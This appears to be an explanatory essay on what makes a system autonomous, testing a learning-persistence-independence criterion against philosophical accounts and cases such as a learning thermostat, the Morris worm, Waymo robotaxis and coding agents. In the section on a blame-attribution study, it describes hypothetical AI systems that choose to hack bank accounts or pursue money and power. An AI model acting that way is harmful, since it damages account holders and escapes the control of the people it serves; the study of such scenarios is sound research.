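A system can learn only if something in it lasts. If a tutoring program explains fractions better on Friday because of a pupil's mistakes on Monday, it must have kept some trace of those mistakes until then. The two-copy test shows that this holds in general. Apart from chance, what a system does depends only on its present input and its internal state when that input arrives. Two copies that receive the same input can therefore act differently only if their states differ. The copies started out identical, so the difference must come from their histories, and it must have lasted until the input arrived.

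Suppose the persistence condition requires only that a trace of experience last until it affects behaviour. Every system that meets the learning condition then meets the persistence condition too. Writing L, P and I for the three conditions as before, L implies P, so

(L and P and I) is equivalent to (L and I).

On this reading, the persistence condition adds nothing. It matters only if it requires more, such as stored state that outlasts the task.

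In 2023, Boiko and colleagues built Coscientist, a system that uses the language model GPT-4 to search the web, read equipment manuals, write code and operate laboratory devices to carry out chemical reactions. According to van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, it can use what it reads in a manual later in the same experiment, but it returns to its initial instructions when the experiment ends. It therefore learns, if learning is defined fairly leniently, but carries nothing over to the next experiment.

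How a system learns can also affect whether it meets the independence condition. *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* (Covrigaru and Lindsay, 1991) treats "freedom from programming" as part of independence. On this view, others may teach an autonomous system through its senses, but nobody should need to change its internals directly. A robot that improves only because engineers rewrite its software every evening would not meet the independence condition.

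Independence is also more significant when it lasts longer. A program that runs unsupervised for a month has managed without help that people could have given, while one that finishes in a tenth of a second is unsupervised only because nobody could react in time.

The table gives an example of each combination of met and unmet conditions. A system counts here as learning if experience improves its performance, as persistent if it carries stored state from one task to the next, and as independent if nobody directs it step by step.

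| Learns | Persists | Independent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A self-driving laboratory |
| Yes | Yes | No | A phone keyboard that learns its owner's vocabulary but enters only the words the owner picks |
| Yes | No | Yes | Coscientist |
| Yes | No | No | A chat assistant with no saved notes that improves with examples but needs an instruction for every step |
| No | Yes | Yes | A payroll program with a timer that carries over tax totals |
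| No | Yes | No | A remote-controlled submarine that saves its camera settings between dives |
| No | No | Yes | An ordinary toaster |
| No | No | No | A remote-controlled toy car |

If persistence required only a trace that lasts until it affects behaviour, Coscientist and the chat assistant would also count as persistent, and the two combinations that include learning but not persistence would have no examples.

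### The self-driving laboratory

The thermostat that learns a household's habits meets all three conditions as interpreted in the table. Anyone who denies that it is autonomous must therefore reject the criterion or read it more strictly. The obvious stricter reading is the authority reading of independence, under which the thermostat fails because its owner decides how warm the house should be.

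The self-driving laboratory is a harder case, because it does work that people usually leave to scientists. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil nevertheless call it only self-driven, since people prescribe its work, and they distinguish this from three other kinds of autonomy:

| Kind of autonomy | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driven | Continuing to work without human feedback | A self-driving laboratory |
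| Self-regulating | Keeping oneself alive | A single-celled organism |
| Authentic | Acting in ways that reflect one's own experience, not outside manipulation | A cat |
| Self-governing | Acting on rules one has made for oneself | A human |

A single-celled organism isn't authentic in this sense, because its reaction to light depends on its species rather than its history. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil use authenticity rather than self-government as their standard for agents because they think self-government requires some form of consciousness, and they don't want to assume that only conscious beings can be agents.

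In their account, three factors always influence what an agent does and which goals it forms:

- **Accessible history:** what this particular agent has learned and achieved.
- **Adaptive repertoire:** the ways in which it can act, which it can extend or learn to use differently.
- **External environment:** everything outside the agent.

The agent's actions and goals in turn change all three. Finally, an agent must be able to form new goals while it pursues its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey looking for food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone. It may then start trying to crack open every object it finds, including kinds it has never seen another monkey open.

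Coscientist doesn't meet this standard, because it keeps no history from earlier experiments and can use only four fixed tools. The characters in Smallville, a simulated village that Park and colleagues built in 2023, come closer. A language model controls each character, whose memory starts with a one-paragraph description and grows with experience. When one character invited others to a Valentine's party, those who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that the characters meet their standard within the simulation. Park and colleagues had denied that the characters were genuine agents and compared them to animated Disney characters. Anyone who agrees with Park's group will think Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's standard is too weak as well.

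It is less clear which part of the standard the self-driving laboratory fails. Its past results affect what it does next, and each new hypothesis gives it something new to test. It can't fail just because people gave it its first goals, since van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer, even if the designer is only "mother nature". It seems to lack the ability to take up a new purpose. Suppose a laboratory is looking for a better battery material and one of its samples unexpectedly glows. If it began to study the glow for its own sake, it would have a goal that nobody had given it. A tester could look for this ability by giving two identical laboratories different early results and checking whether they came to pursue different ends, not just different routes to the same end.

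Whether the laboratory refutes the criterion depends on how one reads the independence condition. If the condition requires only that nobody steers or supervises the work, the laboratory meets all three conditions without being authentic, so they aren't sufficient for authentic autonomy. On the authority reading, the laboratory fails the condition because people decide what it investigates, so it isn't a counterexample. But a defender who adopts this reading can no longer count the laboratory as autonomous, or nearly any other machine that people build to do a job for them.

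### The right kinds of goals

Covrigaru and Lindsay wanted to explain why people readily see a dog as autonomous but not a chess computer, even though the computer does something much harder. They argued that the chess computer has the wrong kind of goal. They didn't think unpredictability could explain the difference, because the dog and the computer are both physical systems that obey the same laws.

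They start from a definition by the AI pioneer Allen Newell. If S is the set of states that a system could be in, a goal is a pair

G = {s, F},

where s is the current state and F is the set of final states the system is trying to reach. F is a subset of S, and s is not in F. A chess program's current state is the position on the board, and its final states are the positions in which it has won.

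Covrigaru and Lindsay then ask which differences between goals matter for autonomy:

- **Number:** an autonomous system needs several goals, because with only one it has nothing to choose between.
- **Level:** these must be top-level goals, which the system can pursue independently of each other. Capturing a bishop doesn't count, because it is only a step towards winning.
- **Duration:** some of the goals must be homeostatic, which means that the system has to keep achieving them. A child who agrees to wash the dishes in the sink is finished when they are clean, but a maid whose job is to make sure there are always clean dishes is never finished. Newell's definition doesn't quite cover homeostatic goals, because a system can have one while it is already in a final state.
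- **Source:** it doesn't matter whether the goals are new or who supplied them. The operating system UNIX acquires a new goal whenever a user starts a program, yet most people wouldn't call it autonomous. Someone choosing between television and the cinema decides autonomously even if both options were there all along.

By Covrigaru and Lindsay's standard, a system could meet all three conditions without being autonomous. A chess program could learn from its games, run on a server for years and choose every move itself. It would meet the conditions on fairly lenient readings, but it would still have "a one-track mind". The self-driving laboratory would fail for the same reason if its only goal were to find a better battery material. It would come much closer to passing if it also had to keep its equipment in working order and could choose between that and its research. Covrigaru and Lindsay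 require less than van Lier and Muñoz-Gil on this point, because none of the system's goals has to be new.

A defender of the criterion can reply that the number of goals measures versatility, not autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner that chooses between cleaning the floor and recharging its battery has two goals, one of them homeostatic, but it isn't obviously more autonomous than a chess program that works out its own strategy. The number of goals also depends partly on how they are described, since "win the game" and "don't run out of time" could count as two goals or one.

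Covrigaru and Lindsay would accept much of this. They say that whether a system seems autonomous depends on the observer, and they list ten features that make people more inclined to see it as autonomous. These include lasting much longer than it takes to achieve a single goal, not being fully under outside control, and needing no further programming. The list includes versions of the persistence and independence conditions, but treats them as matters of degree rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

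### Acting for reasons

Hooker and Kim argue that seeing a system as having goals isn't enough to make it autonomous. They object that if autonomy is only a matter of perception, it is hard to see how free choice and ethics are possible. They propose that behaviour is autonomous action if one can explain it both by its physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only physical explanations. When someone holds their breath to stop the hiccups, nerves and muscles explain the behaviour, but so does the person's thought that it might help.

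Their argument then goes further:

1. An action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. So no autonomous action is unethical.

The third step relies on Immanuel Kant's idea that if a reason justifies an action for one person, it justifies the action for everyone in the same position. Suppose someone lies because it is convenient. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, so lying would no longer work. Hooker and Kim conclude that the liar's reasons are contradictory and can't explain the lie.

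On this account, a self-driving laboratory could meet all three conditions without being autonomous. If a neural network chooses the next experiment, the network's output is a cause of what the laboratory does but not a reason for it. To be autonomous, the laboratory would also need to supply reasons for what it does and check that they were coherent.

The conclusion is hard to accept about people, let alone machines. A burglar who spends months studying a building, and who can explain every step of the plan, seems to act autonomously. If the burglary weren't autonomous, it would be hard to say why the burglar deserves more blame than someone who takes the wrong coat by mistake. The second step is the weakest. "I lied because it was convenient" adequately explains a lie, even if the liar couldn't want everyone to follow the same policy.

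The criterion could also require an autonomous system to act for reasons, even if they aren't good ones. This is more plausible than requiring good reasons, but it is difficult to test. An automated laboratory could print "I chose this sample because the last one was unstable" after every decision, whatever the actual cause. A tester would have to find out whether the instability affected the choice, for example by changing the earlier result and seeing whether the laboratory chose a different sample.

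### A history without another agent behind it

Gudmunsen adds a condition about a system's past, whereas the additions so far concern what it is like now. His condition, which he calls Agentless Sources, is that the main cause of an action must not be something another agent did. The main cause is, roughly, whatever has the strongest and most dependable influence on the action. Unlike Hew's regress, this condition doesn't count against every system with a human at the start of its history, because that human's influence may be weaker than other influences.

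Gudmunsen supports the condition with a variation on a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Diana designs a human embryo in such detail that the person it becomes, Ernie, will do everything she has planned. Ernie may be clever and reflective, but he doesn't seem responsible for what he does. Ordinary parents don't have this sort of influence. They decide to have a child, but chance and evolution determine the child's genes. Upbringing may produce some of a person's habits, but usually not most of what they do.

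It makes no difference whether the other agent intended the result. Suppose Diana foresees that her plan for Ernie will also change his mother, but doesn't care. Gudmunsen thinks Diana has manipulated the mother too. But the philosopher John Martin Fischer uses similar cases to argue that if intentions don't matter, it is unclear why an agent's involvement should matter at all.

Mele challenges Gudmunsen's condition with the case of Beth, who passes through an electrical field that happens to give her exactly the same psychology as another woman, Ann. Mele thinks that Beth has lost her autonomy. Under Gudmunsen's condition, she still qualifies because no agent was responsible for the change, but she would not if someone had arranged it. Gudmunsen accepts this result. He argues that people don't escape responsibility because of bad luck in where they were born, but they may if someone else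 arranged their circumstances to make them act in a certain way.

Gudmunsen applied this to machines in 2023 and concluded that most of what every existing artificial system did came from design. A designer has a purpose and would change the design if circumstances threatened that purpose. For instance, someone designing a golf ball for the moon would make it heavier to allow for the weaker gravity.

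For a learning system, however, the answer may vary from one action to another. The engineers are the most dependable cause of an automated laboratory's search for battery materials. But suppose the laboratory tests a certain sample on Tuesday because of Monday's results, and the engineers did not know what those results would be. The results may then have influenced that choice more than the engineers did, in which case the laboratory would be autonomous over the choice of sample but not over the project.

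Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives a general reason to resist such conditions, which is that an account of agency should be "origin-neutral" and not settle in advance that only products of evolution can be agents. This doesn't fully answer Gudmunsen, who would let some evolved artificial systems qualify. But it raises the question of why two machines that work in exactly the same way should be judged differently because of their origins.

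History can matter even when it leaves no visible trace. A perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery because of where it came from. Whether history matters to autonomy in the same way depends on why someone is asking if a machine is autonomous. Whether a designer was behind the machine's behaviour is relevant to deciding who is to blame for an accident, but not to deciding whether the machine currently needs a supervisor.

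### A working definition for engineers

An engineer could reply that these additions don't matter in practice. A manager deciding how many people should stay in the laboratory overnight needs to know whether it will keep running and adapt when an experiment fails, but doesn't need to know whether its goals are authentic. On this view, the three-part criterion is a working definition that describes how engineers use the word "autonomy", and a philosopher who uses the word differently hasn't refuted it.

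Laws and standards give this reply some support. Hooker and Kim, who disapprove of the practice, report that a California law defines autonomous vehicle technology as able to drive without "active physical control or monitoring" by a human operator. An IEEE ethics initiative endorses the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention.

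Both definitions, however, support only the independence condition. A car whose software never changed could satisfy the California definition, and a missile that worked only once could satisfy the Red Cross's. An engineer who also wants to require learning and persistence needs another reason, such as the practical one that a machine working alone for months will probably have to adapt.

A working definition also can't support conclusions that depend on another meaning of "autonomy". Hooker and Kim imagine a care robot that finds its own way of making dinner and puts its owner's cat in the microwave. The robot may well be autonomous in the engineer's sense, but it doesn't follow that it understood what it was doing or deserves the blame.

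### A profile instead of a threshold

Dung avoids having to draw a line by giving each system a profile of its agency with five dimensions, one of which is autonomy. The last column compares each dimension with the three-part criterion.

| Dimension | What it measures | Closest condition |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Whether the system seeks or maintains certain states | None |
| Autonomy | Whether it can start acting by itself, and how much it relies on learning | Learning and independence |
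| Efficacy | Whether it can affect the world without someone else's help | Independence |
| Planning | How far ahead it can make decisions that depend on each other | None |
| Intentionality | Whether it acts for reasons that it can reflect on | None |

Persistence has no dimension of its own, although a system could hardly carry out a long plan without it. A system has a minimal degree of autonomy if it can start acting without a prompt, as an animal can but a television can't. It has a high degree if it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.

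Unlike Dung's account, the three-part criterion doesn't require a system to have goals. A robot that moved entirely at random could start by itself and need no help, but it wouldn't be trying to do anything. Dung therefore requires at least minimal goal-directedness before a system can score on any other dimension. The three-part criterion also excludes this robot, but only because the robot doesn't learn.

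In Dung's view, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Many pairs of systems can't be ranked this way. A self-driving laboratory acts on the physical world, so it scores higher on efficacy than a program that plays a video game. If the game program plans further ahead, neither has more agency overall. Labeling each system only "autonomous" or "not autonomous" would hide these differences.

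Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil defend a threshold because people treat agents differently from machines. Someone whose cat likes pushing things off tables learns to expect this and stops leaving mugs there. People may also trust an agent with responsibilities, whereas they rely on a machine and keep safeguards in case it fails. If a system only resembles an agent, people need to know to keep the safeguards.

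People can use a profile to make the yes-or-no decisions they have to make. A hospital could require a nurse on call for every robot that can physically move a patient, however little the robot plans ahead. An airline might care more about planning. Each could set its own threshold on the dimension that matters to it, instead of using a single threshold for every purpose.

### Moral responsibility

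A bear that steals food from campers can learn, lives for years and acts without human control, but hardly anyone thinks it deserves moral blame. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) use the bear to show that an agent can act with a purpose without being a moral agent, one that others can hold responsible for what it does. The same point applies to artificial agents, so a machine that meets all three conditions might have no more moral responsibility than the bear.

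Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, sets out what else a robot would need. It must meet three requirements:

- **Autonomy:** no other agent or user directly controls the robot. Sullins takes the word in what he calls "the engineering sense".
- **Intentionality:** its behaviour is so complex that people can make sense of it only by supposing that it means to do good or harm.
- **Responsibility:** people can make sense of its behaviour only by supposing that it has a duty to someone else, as a robot nurse might have to a patient.

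Bacteria, computer viruses and simple autonomous robots meet Sullins's first requirement for moral agency, but he says that this alone doesn't make them responsible moral agents. But his other two requirements are fairly easy to meet, because the robot only has to appear to have intentions and beliefs.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objects that a robot can never be a moral agent because it does only what its program makes it do. His laboratory's robot, PERI, either holds on to a globe, which stands for doing right, or drops it, which stands for doing wrong, and its program determines which it does. Adding a random element wouldn't help, because chance would then determine the outcome. Sullins replies, much as Behdadi and Munthe do, that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry shape people's choices too. That is a good answer to someone who demands complete freedom from outside influence,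 but it doesn't show that apparent intentions are enough.

#### Whether responsibility requires consciousness

The philosopher Himma describes a more demanding standard, which he regards as the usual one. A moral agent must be able to choose its actions freely and must know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves understanding ideas such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic moral principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that both abilities require consciousness. He adds that it makes sense to praise or punish only beings that can feel things like pride and shame.

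Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that an entity could have the necessary abilities without any conscious experience. For example, someone may believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. Similarly, someone who intends to raise an arm may notice the arm's weight without feeling the intention. If beliefs, desires and intentions don't have to be felt, Semler argues, a system that was never conscious could still act intentionally.

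This is a serious challenge to the claim that moral abilities require consciousness, although Kaitlyn might not be able to have any beliefs if she had never been conscious of anything. Himma's point about punishment is separate, because a court could decide that an unconscious robot had knowingly broken a rule and still see no sense in punishing it.

Formosa and colleagues leave open whether a limited form of moral agency is possible without consciousness. They imagine a future system that could identify the moral considerations in many unfamiliar situations, weigh them and act on the result. They also argue that a being must be conscious for others to have moral duties towards it. If they are right, and such a system could be a moral agent without being conscious, it could have duties to people even though people had none to it.

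Formosa and colleagues set a much higher standard for full autonomy than for this limited moral agency. The agent's values must be its own, and it must be able to reflect on them and change them. It also needs a reasonable range of options. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He has a choice but isn't directing his own life. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise. A self-driving laboratory could meet all three conditions of the criterion and still fall far short of this standard.

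### How people assign causality and blame

People already blame machines. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested whether people blame an AI system more when it has more freedom. Their results show how people assign responsibility, not who deserves it. In five online studies, participants from Britain and the United States read a short story in which someone's bank account was hacked. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on several measures, including how far it caused the loss and how much blame it deserved. The first study had 50 participants, and each of the others had about 160.

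The second study varied what the AI system chose for itself. In the first version, the user told it to make money by hacking bank accounts. In the second, the user told it only to make money, and the system chose to hack accounts. In the third, the system decided to seek money and power and chose to hack accounts. Different participants read each version. The effect size d is the average gap between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

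| What the AI system chose | Causality: AI / user | d | Blame: AI / user | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor means | 62 / 82 | 0.52 | 47 / 87 | 0.96 |
| The means | 80 / 51 | 0.69 | 74 / 50 | 0.48 |
| The goal and the means | 78 / 48 | 0.58 | 73 / 49 | 0.44 |

Participants held the user more responsible when the user had ordered the hacking, and the AI system more responsible when it had chosen to hack. Letting the system also choose its goal made no significant difference to the causality ratings, although philosophers who care about where an agent's goals come from would have expected a difference.

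Autonomy may not be the only reason for the difference between the first two versions. In the version where the system was free to choose the means, the user also made an innocent request instead of ordering a crime. Participants might have blamed the user less for that reason, even if they had no view about how autonomous the system was.

The third study reversed the roles, with the AI system giving instructions and a human carrying them out. A human who followed an order to hack accounts got a blame rating of about 87, compared with 47 for an AI system that followed the same order from a human. Participants seem to have accepted following orders as an excuse for the AI system but not for the human. When the AI system asked only for money and the human chose to hack, the human's rating was 94 and the system's was 25, a very large difference (d = 1.80).

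In the second-to-last study, participants also read about a developer who had skipped safety tests. They gave the user lower ratings but rated the AI system about the same as before. The final study described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the user had asked only for money, the user's average causality rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. If jurors reason the same way, a lawyer could make a user seem less responsible just by describing the AI system in more detail.

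## The criterion applied to five systems

Carro and Lagnado found that dividing an AI system into parts changed how much responsibility participants assigned to its user. Such a division can also change whether the system counts as autonomous. This section compares a learning thermostat, the Morris worm, a robotaxi, a coding agent and a human employee, using one lenient and one strict reading of each condition.

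| Condition | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The system gets better at its task with experience | Experience comes to outweigh what the designer built in |
| Persistence | A process keeps running throughout the period | The same agent lasts through restarts and updates, and still acts on its earlier commitments |
| Independence | Nobody directs the system step by step | Nobody is entitled to decide what it pursues |

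The most extreme readings of the conditions are less useful here, because either almost everything passes or almost every machine fails. A system that fails a condition gets no verdict, since the conditions are only jointly sufficient. The result for each condition is worth recording as well as the verdict. Lassiter and Bent's survey of agent evaluations similarly treats learning, autonomy and temporal coherence (keeping memory, context and intent consistent) as separate dimensions of how agent-like a system is.

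### A thermostat that learns a household's schedule

Suppose a family buys a thermostat with a factory schedule that warms the house at 7:00 every morning. The family gets up at 6:00, so somebody turns the dial. The thermostat records each turn and shifts its schedule to match. The system being assessed is the unit on the wall, including its software and stored schedule, and the assessment period is its first winter.

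The thermostat meets all three conditions on the lenient readings. Suppose the family corrects it 14 times in the first week and once in the tenth. If a new, identical unit would still need about 14 corrections a week, the thermostat has improved at its task. It also runs all winter, and by the tenth week people rarely correct it.

It also does well on the strict readings. Suppose the factory time has the same weight as 5 days of observation. After 45 mornings on which the family gets up at 6:00, the schedule has moved to

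(5 × 7:00 + 45 × 6:00) / 50 = 6:06.

A unit with a factory time of 8:00 would have reached 6:12. The two units started an hour apart and ended six minutes apart, so experience has largely outweighed the design. The schedule survives a power cut, and warming the house at the learned time is about as close as a thermostat comes to keeping a commitment. The thermostat fails only the strict reading of independence, because the family sets the temperature, so whether it counts as autonomous depends on which of the two readings is used.

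The lenient verdict also depends on when the evaluator watches the thermostat. In the first week, it learns a lot, but somebody keeps turning the dial. In the tenth, it runs almost alone but learns very little, because the family has nearly stopped correcting it. An evaluator who watched only one of these weeks would doubt that it both learned and operated without human control. This is because the thermostat learns from being controlled. When somebody turns the dial down at 22:00, they set the temperature for tonight and also provide evidence about what the family will want tomorrow. A robot that learns by exploring a building, by contrast, can learn while operating without human control.

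### The Morris worm

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another over the internet. It spread much faster than he had intended, and he couldn't stop it. The usual rough estimate is that it affected 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the internet at the time.

The system could be a single copy or all the copies together. A single copy lasted only until an administrator removed it, while the group lasted for days. If the system is the group, and the period runs from its release to its removal, it meets the lenient persistence condition. It fails the strict one because nothing made the copies a single agent. No copy had a better claim than the others to be the original, and nobody had named a successor.

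The worm easily meets the lenient independence condition, since nobody directed it once it was running. The strict reading is harder to apply. Morris had decided what the program would do but could not change it afterwards. The owners of a space probe that has lost radio contact are in a similar position, and they still have authority over it. Morris, however, had no right to run his program on other people's computers, so it is odd to say he was entitled to decide what it did there.

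The criterion gives no verdict on the worm because the worm didn't learn. Its last copies spread the same way as its first, and a copy that had run for a day spread no better than a new one. This result depends on taking learning to require improvement. The worm would probably pass the history reading, as a lamp with a toggle switch does, because nearly any running program keeps some record of what it has done.

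This case also shows that a system needs no particular skill to operate without human control. The worm escaped its author's control because he misjudged how it would spread, not because it was good at anything that normally requires a person. A lorry rolling downhill with failed brakes meets the same condition. Only the criterion's learning condition excludes both. On the lenient readings, a similar program that became better at spreading would count as autonomous, although it would have no more influence over its own purpose than the worm had.

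### A robotaxi

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo robotaxis entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year. Similar incidents in May had led to the first pause, and freeway rides had gradually resumed from late July. The cars still provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

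May to November is a useful period because it includes one round of mistakes, an attempt to correct them, and another round of mistakes. The boundary could include either a single car and its software or the whole fleet and the engineers who update it.

#### Whether the car or the fleet learns

In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A recall of this kind aims to give every car the same correction. If nothing else changed, a car that had driven into a closure in April hadn't itself learned from the experience, because in July it was no better at avoiding closures than a car that had spent the spring in a depot.

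The fleet is a better candidate, since the mistakes of some cars led to changes in all of them, but those changes weren't necessarily improvements. The DMV found that the cars kept entering active construction zones after the corrections, which is at best weak evidence that the fleet had got better at recognising them. An evaluator would need to know how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after the new software. The case of the three cars near Burlingame is also inconclusive. The first car's experience didn't keep the other two out, but if they arrived close together, there may have been no time to pass anything on.

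Waymo's safety figures don't show whether its fleet learns from experience. The company found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The learning condition requires comparing the fleet with its own past rather than with human drivers, because a fleet could have been that safe from its first day and never improved. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that the constant changes to Waymo's software and cars make such totals hard to interpret. Those changes would be useful for assessing learning if the company published crash rates for each version.

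Even if the fleet did improve, engineers had to reprogram it. That would violate Covrigaru and Lindsay's requirement that nobody should need to change an autonomous system's internals directly. It doesn't violate the lenient independence condition, because engineers who write new software between drives aren't directing the drives. However, the fleet fails on the strict reading of learning, because people decide how its experience changes the software.

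#### What the remote staff do

Reimer says "It is not autonomous driving", because people work behind the scenes. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that in February the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half are in the Philippines and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

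Waymo maintains that its remote assistance workers advise the car's driving software but don't steer or drive the car. The one exception is an emergency team based in the United States, which can move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Ed Markey, a US senator, wrote to seven companies about their remote staff. His office's *remote assistance investigation report* (2026) similarly describes operators who give approvals or clarifications when the software meets a difficult or confusing situation, while the software remains responsible for driving.

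Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 70 × 24 × 7 = 11,760 hours of work a week. The cars were providing more than 400,000 rides a week at the time, so even if the staff were never idle, they could give each ride less than two minutes on average, which is too little time to steer a car across a city.

Waymo reports a median one-way signal delay of about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 7 metres in 250 milliseconds, whereas a command to a rover on Mars takes minutes to arrive. A remote worker could therefore often step in soon enough to change the result if she were watching. But there are about 43 cars on average for each person on duty, so she usually isn't. Under the test that requires attention, time and willingness, the staff control a car when it sends a request for help, but not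 during the rest of the drive.

Reimer and Waymo can therefore agree about what the staff do and still disagree about whether the car is autonomous. The car meets the independence condition if only step-by-step direction counts as control, but fails it if occasional approval also counts. Treating the staff as part of the system wouldn't help Waymo much, because they use their own judgement and the larger system would still depend on human decisions.

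#### The freeway ban

The ban changed how independently the same cars operated. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo continued to test on freeways after the ban with trained specialists behind the wheel. A car that had driven itself on the freeway on 10 November might have had a specialist ready to take over there two days later, while it still drove on city streets with nobody at the wheel. An evaluator therefore has to record the type of road as well as the car.

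The DMV acted six days after the incident near Burlingame, too late to affect that drive, but it could decide whether there would be another drive. Passengers choose where the cars go, Waymo decides which cities they serve, and the state decides which roads they may use. A robotaxi therefore fails the strict independence condition in several ways.

On the lenient readings, the result depends on whether the system is a single car or the fleet with its engineers. A single car passes on persistence and independence but not on learning, so it gets no verdict. The fleet with its engineers would be autonomous if its driving had improved. Both keep a continuous identity through software updates, because the company and the state hold records that link each car to its past, but they fail the other strict readings.

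### A language-model coding agent

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code. On Monday morning, a user might give it a bug to fix in a payment program and collect the result at lunchtime.

#### One session with fixed weights

If the system is the model, its tools and the text of the session, and the period is the four hours from the request to the finished change, the agent meets all three conditions on the lenient readings and is therefore autonomous. It improves with experience because, if a command has changed since the model's training, it can find the new one after an error message and use it for the rest of the session. It also keeps running throughout the period, and nobody directs its steps.

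On Tuesday, the agent has no record of Monday and goes back to the old command. An evaluator who had chosen a week as the period would have found no lasting improvement and no process that ran all week. The verdict on the lenient readings therefore depends on the period chosen. On the strict readings, the agent learns only on some points and only until the session ends, it doesn't persist, and the user decides what it works on.

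GitLab (2026), whose platform programmers use to store and review code, describes teams that give long tasks to agents running on Google's model Gemini 4 Argon and then review the results. Google trained the model to pause for confirmation before an irreversible step. The user has the role that Feng and colleagues call approver, so nobody steers the agent as it writes code, but someone has to approve the code before it becomes part of the product. Whether the agent operates without human control therefore depends on whether the evaluator considers writing the code or releasing it.

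An agent can also run without human control and still fail at its task. In GitLab's own evaluation, the model completed 93.3% of the tasks and resolved 73.3% with changes that passed the tests. If both figures cover the same tasks, the agent reached the end of about one task in five without human control but had no working solution.

#### How much work agents do unaided

The developers' own figures suggest that coding agents often work without step-by-step direction, but each company counts something different.

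| Developer and date | What the company counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents completed unaided | 46% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Research tasks of four to eight hours that agents completed unaided | 35% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2026 | Proposed code changes that people handed entirely to an agent | 11.9% |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Research and development that its model Claude "leads" | 26% |

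The task lengths in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) are estimates of how long a person would need. The success rates are also estimates, and they vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded unaided in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that people often have to supervise the agents closely, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

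Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" so that other developers know how an agent behaves. Because the rates range from 25% to 79%, developers would learn very little from one certificate for all of an agent's work, so a certificate would have to specify the task.

According to Google DeepMind figures cited in the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's input, and a person checked every change before release. Measuring independence by who wrote the code would therefore give a much higher figure than measuring it by whether a person took part. Google's model safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) likewise finds that AI is automating some parts of research while people remain involved.

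Anthropic's figure depends on what "leads" means. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* explains that Claude leads a task if it turns a broad request into a finished result while a person mainly reviews and approves. Claude is then independent if independence means working without steering, but not if it means working without supervision.

None of these figures shows that an agent learned from experience. OpenAI estimates that success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but it also reports that AI systems became more capable over the year. As with the robotaxis, later versions may have done better without any one agent learning from its own mistakes. Only a comparison between an agent and a fresh copy of the same version would show whether the agent had learned.

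#### Memory between sessions

Now suppose the agent saves notes, the notes count as part of the system, and the period is three months. The agent writes down the new command on Monday and uses it at once on Tuesday, so it has carried an improvement from one session to the next. On the lenient readings, it is autonomous over a week or a month as well as a morning, if pauses between tasks don't count as breaks in the process. It also comes much closer to meeting the strict persistence condition, because it can act on earlier commitments. For example, it might promise on Monday to remove a temporary fix once the next version is out, and then do so in March.

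On the strict readings, the agent's learning is still only partial, and its persistence remains doubtful if the developer replaces the model but keeps the notes. The agent fails the strict criterion regardless, because the user and the developer can still decide what it works on. This result depends on the authority reading of independence.

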